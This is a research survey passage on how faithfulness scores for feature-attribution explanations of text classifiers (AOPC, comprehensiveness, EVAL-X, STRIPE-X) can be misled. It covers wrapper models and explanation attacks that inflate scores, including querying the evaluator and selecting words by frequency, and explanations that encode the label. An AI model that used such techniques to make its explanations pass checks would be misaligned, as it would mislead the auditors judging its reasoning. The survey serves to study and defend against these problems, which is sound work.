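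Real models also differ in the highest AOPC they can reach. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the maximum was around 0.3 for one version of RoBERTa (a language model closely related to BERT) and around 0.8 for one version of BERT. A score of 0.25 would be nearly as good as possible for the first model but poor for the second.

### Rescaling by the best and worst order

Edin and colleagues propose placing each score between the two limits for that model and input:

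normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

(The equation printed in their paper subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator, but their algorithm uses the version above.) For comprehensiveness, a score of 1 now means that no order of removal could have done better, and 0 means that none could have done worse. For sufficiency, 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst, unless one reverses the sign again.

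Suppose an explanation of f2 ranks the features 3, 1, 2, 4, wrongly putting a feature with no effect in second place. The drops are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, so its comprehensiveness is 0.80, higher than the 0.75 of the perfect explanation of f1. After normalisation, the flawed explanation gets (0.80 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.82 and the perfect one gets 1.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses a correction that takes less computation, dividing the average drop by the model's output on the natural input. This adjusts for the model's initial confidence but not for how the model combines features. All four toy models output 1.0 on the natural input, so the division would leave their scores unchanged.

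The full normalisation takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the highest and lowest possible AOPC. An exact search covers every order of the features, and 12 features already have 479 million orders. The model's output depends only on which features are missing, so a program that stores its results needs to run the model on only 4,096 different inputs, but that number doubles with each extra feature. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the order one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. They run it once for the highest AOPC and once for the lowest. Keeping five partial orders was enough on four of their five sets of longer texts, but news articles from the AG-News dataset needed 1,000.

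With a beam of five, a text of 100 tokens takes about 50,000 runs of the model, against 100 for the plain score. On a fast graphics card, the search took around a minute per text for BERT. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each, so a thousand of them would occupy one card for about a week. However, the limits don't depend on the attribution method, so one search per text is enough to test any number of methods on that model. The search has to use the same replacement function as the scores. Beam search can also miss the true limits, so a normalised score may fall slightly below 0 or above 1.

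To see how much normalisation matters in practice, Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to twelve language models. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls by 0.2 for every 10% of pairs that swap order.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
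|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87, 0.47 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.89, 0.43 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71, 1.0 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25, 0.67 | 0.90, 0.83 |

On AG-News, the value of 0.25 means that more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places when ranked by comprehensiveness. The effect is much smaller on IMDB. Edin and colleagues describe model rankings as less stable than method rankings on every dataset, but on SNLI the ranking of models by sufficiency didn't change at all.

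Differences between models also remain after normalisation. For DecompX, the best attribution method in the experiment, normalised comprehensiveness on Yelp was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that current attribution methods make assumptions, such as that features act independently, which fit the RoBERTa model less well. That may be right, but a normalised score still depends on the model's output for texts full of mask tokens. It measures how close an explanation comes to the best removal order, which isn't quite the same as how well it describes the model on natural inputs.

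### Masking as an attack on the model

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) examined more closely how masking affects ordinary models. They compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, using Integrated Gradients to rank the tokens. They then replaced the tokens with an "unknown" token, most important first, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens they had to replace. A text whose prediction never changes counts as zero.

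| Dataset | Classification score (F1): BERT, RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT, RoBERTa | Predictions that never changed: BERT, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0, 92.0 | 49.1, 45.5 | 35.0%, 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3, 90.7 | 30.4, 11.8 | 9.0%, 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6, 83.0 | 10.3, 5.0 | 88.0%, 94.0% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0, 74.6 | 67.8, 72.2 | 5.5%, 14.0% |

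On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify about equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. Nearly all of this gap comes from texts whose prediction never changed. Since those count as zero, one can work out the average for the others: about 33 for BERT and 84 for RoBERTa. When RoBERTa's prediction did change, it typically changed after 16% of the tokens, while BERT needed about 67%. The model with the lower score therefore reacted much faster on the texts where it reacted at all. (There were only about 28 of those for RoBERTa, and they aren't the same texts as BERT's.)

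RoBERTa's tendency to keep its prediction is also sensible. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic. BERT scored higher because it changed its prediction on 91% of the sample. Unless that sample was very unusual, BERT must have labelled many harmless comments as toxic once they consisted mostly of "unknown" tokens.

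The score can also penalize a good explanation. Crothers and colleagues masked words in a film review passage that begins "The beautiful images and solemn words", which their classifier rated as positive with 99% confidence. Integrated Gradients picked out "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". Masking those three words lowered the classifier's confidence to 72%, but masking more words raised it back to 95%. The explanation had identified the words that mattered most, but it received the maximum penalty because the classifier happened to treat an almost empty text as positive.

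Crothers and colleagues traced such behaviour to inputs far from the training data. They compared the models' internal representations of whole and masked texts, and found that masking two important tokens in the short SST-2 texts moved the representation well outside its usual range. On the Wikipedia comments, masking moved RoBERTa's representations less than BERT's, which may explain why RoBERTa's predictions changed so rarely.

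They also point out that this test resembles an adversarial attack, in which a small change that shouldn't affect a text's class causes the model to misclassify it. One of their examples is a news item about a vote in Venezuela. Replacing "vote" with "election" made a BERT classifier switch from "world news" to "business news", and so did masking "vote". A security researcher would call the first result a weakness, but under a removal-based score, the second counts as evidence of a faithful explanation.

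Whether a large drop is good therefore depends on whether removing the words should change the prediction. If the words were the insults in a toxic comment, the prediction should change, so a large drop is desirable. If the comment was harmless, a small drop may mean that the model is robust. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) interprets low comprehensiveness this way.

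Training for robustness also affects the score inconsistently. Crothers and colleagues trained another 32 models on adversarial examples and measured their fidelity on normal texts. For BERT on SST-2, fidelity stayed between 45 and 50. For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, it rose from 5 to between 60 and 87, depending on the type of attack used in training. An earlier paper had concluded from such scores that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues think these differences reflect how each model happens to respond to masking, and they advise against using such scores to compare models' interpretability.

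### Recent comparisons between architectures

Researchers still compare faithfulness scores from different models. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture for inputs that combine two sources, such as a film poster and a plot summary. It has separate components for evidence found in one source, in both, or only in their combination. They compare it with a standard transformer on three datasets by setting the top 5% to 30% of the features to zero and recording how much classification performance falls. Performance falls further for the new architecture on all three datasets, which they interpret as stronger faithfulness.

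The comparison is careful. Both architectures use the same pretrained encoders, which stay fixed, so only the part that combines the two sources differs. Kim and colleagues average over three training runs and remove random features as a baseline. In both architectures, removing the features chosen by the attribution methods causes larger drops than removing random ones. This is good evidence that the methods find features that matter to each model.

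The difference in scores is weaker evidence that one model's explanations are more faithful than the other's. Kim and colleagues suggest that the new architecture concentrates importance on a small set of features. f2 and f1 differ in the same way, and the more concentrated model scored higher even though both had perfect explanations. The component that differs between the architectures also processes the zeroed features, so the new version may simply respond to them more strongly. Comparing how far each architecture's drop exceeds its own random baseline would control for part of this, but not for the different limits.

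An audit of models for malnutrition in Madagascar shows the model's influence even more clearly. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) ranks pairs of models and attribution methods by a "Trust Score", half of which comes from a removal test. The test replaces the top-ranked features with their average values. When it replaces 82 of the 83 features, the ranking can hardly matter, and SHAP and LIME get nearly identical values on each model. But the values differ between models, at 0.76 for a random forest, about 0.73 for a neural network and 0.62 for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees.

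XGBoost also scores 0.62 when only three features are replaced. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that the score is no longer informative. But the same pattern would appear if the model relied on no more than three features and both methods had found them, which would be a success. The score is also hard to interpret because their formula gives 1 when removal changes nothing, yet they interpret values near 1 as a noticeable change.

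The problem also affects comparisons between versions of the same model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the two ERASER scores to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. But removing layers may also change how the model responds to incomplete texts, even if the explanations describe it equally well. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores even when two models differ only in the random seed used for training.

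Ranking attribution methods on one fixed model avoids this problem, because every method is scored using the same responses to ablated inputs and the same limits. For a single text, normalisation can't change the order of the methods, since it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. It can change the order of their averages, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range, which explains the small changes in the table above. Edin and colleagues and Crothers and colleagues both consider the unnormalised scores usable for ranking methods on one model. The model's responses may still be odd, as with the film review, so a higher rank is evidence about the explanations only to the extent that the model handles incomplete inputs sensibly.

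### Would normalisation stop a deliberate wrapper?

Edin and colleagues didn't test a manipulated model, but their toy model f1 is simple enough to work out the effect of manipulating it. The effect depends on how selectively the manipulated model responds.

Suppose first that someone changes f1 so that its output is 0 whenever any feature is missing. Every order of removal then has an AOPC of 1.0. The highest and lowest values are equal, so normalising the score would require dividing by zero. In a real model the range would probably be tiny rather than zero, and the normalised scores would mostly reflect noise. Either way, the inflated score would not impress a reader who also sees the highest and lowest values.

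A more selective change to the model can inflate the normalised score too. The worst possible explanation of f1 ranks the features 3, 1, 2, 4, and has an AOPC of 0.50 and a normalised score of 0. The modified model is the same as f1, except that it outputs 0 in three cases: when feature 3 is missing, when 3 and 1 are missing, and when 3, 1 and 2 are missing. Its output with all features present is still 1.0. The lower limit of the AOPC rises to 0.625 and the upper limit to 1.0. The explanation that was worst for f1 now has an AOPC of 1.0, so its normalised score is 1. The explanation that was best for f1 still has an AOPC of 0.75, but its normalised score falls to 0.33.

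Normalisation can't prevent this because it takes the limits from the manipulated model. It does make the manipulation harder, because this version of the test removes one token at a time. A detector would have to pick up a single missing word in a long review and respond differently depending on which word it was.

### Training a model on the scores

Yoshikawa and Iwata made the insertion and deletion scores part of a model's training. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) does the same with comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text classifiers. Gradients can't pass through the choice of top tokens, so in most versions the added penalties for low scores adjust the classifier to fit the explanations but don't adjust the component that produces them.

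The scores vary with the training objective. In one setup on SST-2, training on comprehensiveness alone gave scores of 0.350 for comprehensiveness and −0.310 for sufficiency, while training on sufficiency alone gave 0.166 and −0.152, respectively. Accuracy was about 94% both times.

Chan and colleagues also trained classifiers with four different sources of explanations, including random ones. Their results on SST-2 help to separate better explanations from higher scores:

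| Classifier and explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Integrated Gradients with 3 steps | 0.119 | −0.258 |
| Ordinary, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps | 0.265 | −0.199 |
| Ordinary, Integrated Gradients with 1,000 steps | 0.278 | −0.195 |
| Trained on random importance scores | 0.171 | −0.327 |
| Trained on words that human annotators marked | 0.232 | −0.249 |
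| Trained on words that the annotators didn't mark | 0.242 | −0.357 |
| Trained on Integrated Gradients with 3 steps | 0.292 | −0.171 |

After training, random explanations had higher comprehensiveness than 3-step Integrated Gradients had on the ordinary model. Words the annotators left unmarked scored about as well as the words they marked. So a rise in comprehensiveness after such training is weak evidence of better explanations. Sufficiency is harder to improve this way. It was worse for both random and unmarked words, and for random words the sum of the two scores was slightly lower than on the ordinary model. Only explanations with some connection to the model or the class did well on both scores.

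Training on Integrated Gradients produces the clearest apparent gain, raising comprehensiveness from 0.119 to 0.292, but the three steps used give only a rough approximation of the method. With 1,000 steps, Integrated Gradients reaches 0.278 on the unmodified classifier. More accurate computation thus accounts for about nine tenths of the apparent gain in comprehensiveness and about seven tenths of the gain in sufficiency. The remaining gain is small compared with the variation between training runs. Chan and colleagues' version is much faster, taking 8 milliseconds per text while the 1,000-step version takes nearly two seconds, but it is less clear that its explanations are more faithful than carefully computed ones.

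Chan and colleagues' tests on other datasets are also hard to interpret. Classifiers trained on film reviews often kept good faithfulness scores on tasks they couldn't perform, such as detecting hate speech, and the researchers conclude that faithfulness generalises across tasks. This may be true, since an explanation can be faithful to a wrong prediction. But the scores would also carry over if the classifiers had learned to make less confident predictions, whatever the task, when certain kinds of words are missing.

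Such training improves explanations when it makes the model rely on the highlighted features in natural inputs. If the model treats natural inputs as it did before and has only learned new responses to ablated ones, training has changed the score without improving the explanations. The strictest way to ensure that the model relies on the highlighted features is a pipeline in which one component selects words and a second sees only those words. The other words then can't directly affect the second component's prediction, although Chan and colleagues note that such pipelines usually classify less accurately and guarantee only sufficiency.

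Some researchers think training is the right solution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that current explanations fail because models weren't trained to make attributions valid, and proposes building attributions into training. That could work, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't confirm it if they were also the training objective. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains classifiers on attributions and reports the two scores for the resulting models, so it is again comparing different models. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains only the component that produces the explanations and doesn't change the model. That component may still learn to exploit weaknesses in the scores, but it can't change how the model responds to ablated inputs, so its results can be compared with those of other attribution methods on the same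 model.

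## Scoring with a separate evaluator model, and explanations that encode the label

Wrappers, differences between ordinary models and training on the scores all affect the score through the explained model's responses to ablated inputs. One defence is to test explanations on a separate evaluator model, such as EVAL-X, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed. For a given set of explanations, a wrapper around the explained model can't change this score, because the test never runs that model on an ablated input. Inflating the score therefore requires changing the explanations, and Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to do so.

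### Explanations that work as a code

Jethani and colleagues were mainly concerned with pipelines in which a selector picks some features and a predictor sees only those. Developers often train the two together, and the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of features. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that outputs a full stop whenever a review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from one punctuation mark, but the mark doesn't explain the label, because the selector has already made the decision.

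An explanation can encode the label with very few features. Jethani and colleagues prove that a single selected feature can convey the class if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels per image and ten classes. When L2X, an existing method, selected just one pixel per image, its predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, far more than one pixel's brightness could allow.

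Hooker and colleagues' retraining test doesn't solve this problem, because a new model trained on the selected pixels would learn the code too. The evaluator has to learn how the features relate to the label without learning from the selector's choices.

### How EVAL-X works

1. Take the training inputs with their true labels. For each input, toss a coin for every feature, and mask the feature if the coin lands tails.
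2. Train the evaluator to predict the true label from the remaining features.
3. For each test input, mask everything except the features that the explanation selected, and run the evaluator on the result.
4. Record how often the evaluator predicts the true label. This is the eACC. The eAUROC is the matching value of AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones.
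5. Compare both with the accuracy and AUROC of the classifier that came with the explanations. A large drop suggests a code.

The coin tosses don't depend on the input, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which features are masked. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible evaluator under this training gives the correct probability of each class for any subset of features.

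On MNIST, the test exposed the codes clearly:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | eACC |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The eACC of L2X is about the same as guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues developed REAL-X, which also trains its predictor on random masks. They asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X came first almost every time. The radiologists ranked the other three methods in the reverse order of their eACC, but those values were all between 51% and 54% on 300 images, so their order may be due to chance.

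When coin tosses decide which tokens to mask, an average film review of 774 tokens keeps about 387 and almost never fewer than 340. An explanation of ten tokens, or even 100, is then unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, so the evaluator has an out-of-distribution problem too. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X performs about as well as separate models trained on each subset of features, but training a model for every subset of a long text is infeasible. Varying the share of masked tokens from text to text, as LIME does with its samples, should cover short explanations better.

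### Two attacks that change the explanation

Hsia and colleagues tested two ways of producing explanations for the film reviews in Movies. Both use the explained model only to get its predicted label.

One attack compares how often each token appears in positive and negative training reviews. If the model predicts "positive" for a test review, the attack selects the tokens in that review with the highest ratio of positive to negative frequency. If the model predicts "negative", it uses the inverse ratio. In the experiment, the predicted label could be recovered from the selected tokens for every review, so the accuracy remained at the original model's 92.5%.

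In the other attack, someone with a copy of EVAL-X can try the tokens of a review one at a time and select any token for which the evaluator outputs the predicted label. Hsia and colleagues argue that these one-token explanations would make eACC equal accuracy, though they report no measurements. An attacker without a copy can train approximations, because the method is simple and uses the same training data as the explained model. Hsia and colleagues trained four with different random seeds and took a majority vote.

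They chose a 10% drop as the threshold for deciding that EVAL-X had detected an attack, and their results imply that they meant percentage points. The threshold is their own, but it fits the MNIST results, where REAL-X lost 7 points and the other methods lost at least 35.

| Tokens selected | Word counts: eACC (drop in points) | Vote of four approximations: eACC (drop in points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% (31.0) | 84.0% (5.0) |
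| 5 | 77.6% (14.9) | not reported |
| 10 | 83.7% (8.8) | 80.0% (12.5) |
| 20 | 89.4% (3.1) | not reported |
| 50 | 91.7% (0.8) | 83.0% (9.5) |
| 70 | not reported | 87.5% (5.0) |
| 100 | 92.4% (0.1) | 91.0% (1.5) |

The rule detects the word-count attack with one or five tokens, and the vote with ten. With ten tokens, little more than 1% of an average review, the word-count attack escapes detection on average. But its eACC had a spread of 5.4 points across five evaluators, so some of them would probably have detected it. The vote only narrowly escapes detection with 50 tokens, and would be detected if the rule's 10% meant a tenth of the accuracy.

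The vote's one-token result also passes, partly because it is compared with an accuracy of 89.0% instead of 92.5%. That accuracy is lower because the vote recovered the predicted label for only 95.5% of the reviews. With one approximation instead of four, eACC averaged 81% to 83% but had a spread of 10 to 13 points across evaluators, which makes that version of the attack unreliable. The AUROC half of the rule detected only the one-token word-count explanations.

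These results come from one small test set, but the word-count attack is strong evidence that a high eACC doesn't require any knowledge of how the model works.

### A definition of encoding

Hsia and colleagues say that an explanation encodes the prediction if it is generated from the predicted label with no other access to the model. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding by what the explanation reveals, regardless of how it was produced.

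An explanation reveals the values of the selected features, and also that the method selected those features and not others. It encodes if the choice of features gives away something about the label that their values don't. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E the event that the method selects v. An explanation method is encoding if, for some explanations that it produces with positive probability,

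P(label | v has values a, and E) ≠ P(label | v has values a)

In the punctuation example, nearly every review contains a full stop, so finding one reveals almost nothing about the review's sentiment, but knowing that the selector chose it reveals the label completely.

Puli and colleagues also give an example with three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation method selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

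Suppose the method shows that a = 1. Judging by this value alone, the label follows a half the time and the unrelated flip b the other half, so

P(label = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

But the method selects a only when c is 1, and in that case the probability is 0.9. The two probabilities differ, so the explanation encodes the label. It omits c, the flip that determined which of the others mattered. Selecting c as well would remove the problem. So would always selecting a, though that would be less informative.

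Jethani and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. For a patient with chest pain, the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more relevant to the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the more relevant image leaves out the troponin level that made it more relevant.

### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues set two standards for a score. Under weak detection, no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. Under strong detection, every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

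The retraining test of Hooker and colleagues and a related test called FRESH both fail even the weak standard. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both tests give a high score to an explanation if the features it leaves out can't predict the label. In the coin example, the encoding explanation leaves out c and the flip that the label doesn't follow. Together these contain no information about the label, so the explanation gets a perfect score.

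For EVAL-X, Puli and colleagues use the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label. They prove that this version meets the weak standard but not the strong one. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of features, given their values)

The term in brackets is a conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. The weight α was 20 in their experiments. The coin example is simple enough to work out all the scores for a perfect evaluator:

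| Features selected | Encodes? | eACC | EVAL-X, log version | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the flip that the label follows | No | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the flip that the label follows | Yes | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The log version ranks the encoding explanation below the best one but above the other two. Only STRIPE-X ranks it last. Accuracy does worst, since it gives the encoding explanation the same score as the best one. Puli and colleagues found similar ties in their simulations for both accuracy and AUROC, the two measures that Jethani and colleagues and Hsia and colleagues report.

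Jethani and colleagues' own results show an early sign of this problem. In one of their artificial datasets, a feature like c determined which of the other features mattered, but L2X selected it only 24.3% of the time. L2X's eACC was still 68.4%, slightly higher than the 67.1% accuracy of its own predictor, so a rule based on a drop in accuracy would not have detected the problem.

STRIPE-X also provides a threshold for detecting encoding. With two equally common classes, a non-encoding explanation can't score below −0.69, the score for having no information about the label, so a lower score indicates encoding if the estimates are accurate. But the guarantee of strong detection holds only for a large enough α, and weaker encoding requires a larger α. At α = 20, an explanation that encodes only slightly can still score well.

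Estimating the penalty requires another model. This model predicts whether the method would select those features, once from the selected values and the label, and once from the values alone. The penalty is multiplied by α = 20, so any error in the estimate is too. Puli and colleagues report that this setting placed known encoding explanations below known non-encoding ones in their experiments. Anyone using STRIPE-X on new data would need to build similar test cases.

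### Can real evidence also encode?

The word-count attack is a hard case because its tokens are real evidence. A word much more common in negative reviews does make a negative label more likely. The attack can still encode the label under Puli and colleagues' definition.

Suppose the word "dull" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative, and the model classifies all 100 correctly. In the 20 positive reviews, the attack selects positive words such as "superb" instead. A review that contains "dull" is 80% likely to be negative, but a review for which the attack selects "dull" is certain to be negative. The explanation encodes the label because the selection reveals more about the label than the word itself does. Puli and colleagues prove that a very similar method, which selects the single feature that most favours the predicted class, encodes the label under certain conditions.

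The amount of encoding probably shrinks as the attack selects more tokens. Someone who knows the selection rule can always recover the predicted label, which is right 92.5% of the time. From one selected token, the evaluator is right only 61.5% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the evaluator's trouble with nearly empty texts, but much of it probably comes from information in the choice of token. With 100 tokens, the gap is 0.1 points. Such a small gap doesn't rule out encoding, since eACC didn't detect it in the coin example, but the selected words must contain most of the evidence. Puli and colleagues don't report a STRIPE-X score for these explanations.

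EVAL-X tests whether the selected tokens predict the label, and the tokens in the longer word-count explanations do. Their high scores are therefore not quite the failure that Hsia and colleagues describe, but they don't show that the tokens explain the model.

The attack that queries the evaluator is less defensible. eACC counts a token as a full success even if it gives the predicted class a probability of only 51%, which is hardly evidence at all. The log version would score that token at about −0.67, barely better than the score for having no information. But switching to the log version doesn't fully prevent the attack, because an attacker can look for tokens on which the evaluator is wrongly confident. Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case where a pure-noise explanation gets a perfect score this way.

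Ordinary attribution methods may also encode the label. Many of them, including LIME, usually explain the class the model predicted, and so favour the evidence for that class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines a related problem, label leakage, in which the choice of features gives away the true label. When methods explained the true label, the evaluator predicted it better from the selected features than from all the features. Estimation error couldn't easily explain the gap. Methods that explain the model's probabilities for all classes at once didn't show this leakage.

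### Encoding without intent

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X as a remedy for encoding, but it can also encode. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches. The colour on the left determined which animal picture on the right, the upper or the lower, supplied the label, "cat" or "dog". REAL-X could select only one patch, and on every image it selected the animal that supplied the label and left out the colour, just as the encoding explanation in the coin example leaves out c.

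The size limit explains this result. REAL-X learns to select features that score well with an evaluator like EVAL-X, and under such a limit the encoding explanation often scores best. On these images, it scored −0.41 on the log version, compared with −0.61 for always selecting the lower animal. Size limits are common because short explanations are easier to read.

Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews of the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment about the movie and for the words that explained its answer. In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but not the closing sentence, which determined which of the two adjectives applied.

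The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the encoding penalty, since the EVAL-X part was −0.50. The instructions may have contributed, because they called for both as few words as possible and all the words the model had looked at. The score covers only the five most common selections, and the test used one older model and artificial reviews. The test shows that such explanations can encode the label, but not how often current models produce explanations that do.

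### Evidence for the label or the model's reasons

The most serious objection to a separate evaluator applies even when no explanation encodes the label. Hsia and colleagues note that EVAL-X is more about justifying the label than explaining the model. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants because of their postcode. An explanation that lists their missed payments could score well, because missed payments predict default, while the true explanation could score badly if postcodes predict little. A lender that chose explanations by their EVAL-X scores would then give applicants a false reason.

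A partial answer is to train the evaluator on the explained model's predictions instead of the true labels. Jethani and colleagues' framework allows this, and Puli and colleagues recommend it when the aim is to explain a model. The evaluator then estimates the model's prediction from only some of the features, averaged over the likely values of the missing ones. A wrapper that leaves predictions on natural inputs unchanged would still have no effect on the evaluator.

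This change would help the lender's applicants if postcodes and missed payments were unrelated. But if people in the refused postcodes also miss more payments, missed payments would still predict the model's refusals, so they would score well even though the model doesn't use them. The word-count attack would probably still work too, with the predicted labels in place of the true ones. An evaluator can show that the selected features predict the model's output, but not that the model used them.

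How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor who wants to know which parts of an X-ray indicate an enlarged heart is asking about the label, and the radiologists in Jethani and colleagues' study judged the explanations on that basis. An auditor who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs a test that involves that model. Hase and colleagues therefore keep the explained model in the test and train it on randomly masked inputs, so that its responses to missing features are more meaningful.

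## Training the model on inputs with features removed

Another defence is to include ablated inputs in the explained model's own training. Hase and colleagues developed it for text classifiers.

### What people expect a score to reflect

One argument for training the model on inputs with features removed starts from what people expect of an explanation. Someone who learns that a word was "important" to a prediction will assume that the model learned from its training data to treat that word as evidence. But the model's output also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, and on the model prior, meaning whatever the network's design and training settings favour before it sees any data.

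The training data are the main influence on a model's output for natural inputs, but the seed and the prior matter more for unfamiliar ones, such as the lone mask token in the single-word sentiment example. Hase and colleagues call scores based on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores measure something other than what people think they measure.

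The seed can also have a legitimate effect. Two training runs may produce models that rely on different words in whole texts, and good explanations of them should then differ. The objection applies when the seed changes the score through outputs that the training data did not influence.

### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues call their method Counterfactual Training. It changes only the batches of examples on which the model trains:

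1. Take a batch of training texts with their labels.
2. For each text, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, and then choose at random which ones to keep.
3. Remove the other tokens, and add the resulting copy to the batch with the same label.
4. Train on the doubled batch in the usual way.

A model trained on texts with words removed but their original labels kept should learn to give a probability that fits the remaining evidence, even when the missing words were the ones that justified the label. If 70% of the texts that could have produced a fragment are positive, the best prediction for that fragment is "positive" with a confidence of 0.7.

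The random copies don't match the test exactly, because real explanations don't select tokens at random. Computing real explanations during training could multiply the number of model runs by up to a thousand. Hase and colleagues tried using them only in the last pass over the data, but the explanations kept changing as the model changed. The scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models, which the researchers took as a sign that this version worked less well.

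Another mismatch is that comprehensiveness is calculated on texts that keep 50%, 80%, 90% or 95% of their tokens, but only the 50% level occurs in training. The other three levels lie between the fragments and the whole texts used in training, so the mismatch may do little harm.

The method reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on Evidence Inference, while accuracy on FEVER rose very slightly.

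### Five ways of removing a token

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement functions using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers trained on each of two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (film reviews). They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens for every function, so they attribute the differences in accuracy to how well the models handled each function's replacements.

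| Replacement function | What happens to a removed token | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It keeps its place, but the model can't attend to it | Among the best two |
| Mask token | A special token takes its place | Among the best two |
| Deletion | It disappears, and later tokens move forward | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Its internal representation becomes zero | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
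| Marginalising | A language model fills the gap in several ways, and the test averages over the results | Regularly more than 10 points below the best rule |

The mask token probably does well because BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words before they learned to classify. The poor result for marginalising is harder to interpret. For the other four rules, Hase and colleagues made ten random removals per text and took the majority prediction, which usually helps accuracy, but marginalising is so slow that they made only one. Accuracy may also fall because a plausible filler changes the text's meaning, even though the model has no difficulty with the text. If "great" replaces "terrible", for example, the review looks natural but now supports the wrong label.

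They then applied Counterfactual Training to BERT on SNLI, using every rule except marginalising, which would have required too much computation. Accuracy on ablated inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the rules almost disappeared. The only difference they single out as statistically significant was 2.2 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed. They recommend the attention mask or the mask token for ordinary models, and consider deletion equally suitable after Counterfactual Training.

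### What happens to the scores

The same training changes the faithfulness scores, often substantially. The table compares ordinary BERT models with counterfactual-trained ones, with tokens removed using the attention mask. The scores are on a scale where 1 is full confidence, and higher is better for both. Random search tries up to 1,000 random selections of tokens and keeps the best-scoring one.

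| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, random search | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Sufficiency, random search | Sufficiency, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.02 → −0.15 | −0.44 → −0.33 |
| BoolQ | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.01 → 0.03 | −0.21 → −0.09 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.43 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.17 → 0.13 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| FEVER | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.02 → 0.01 | −0.10 → −0.05 |
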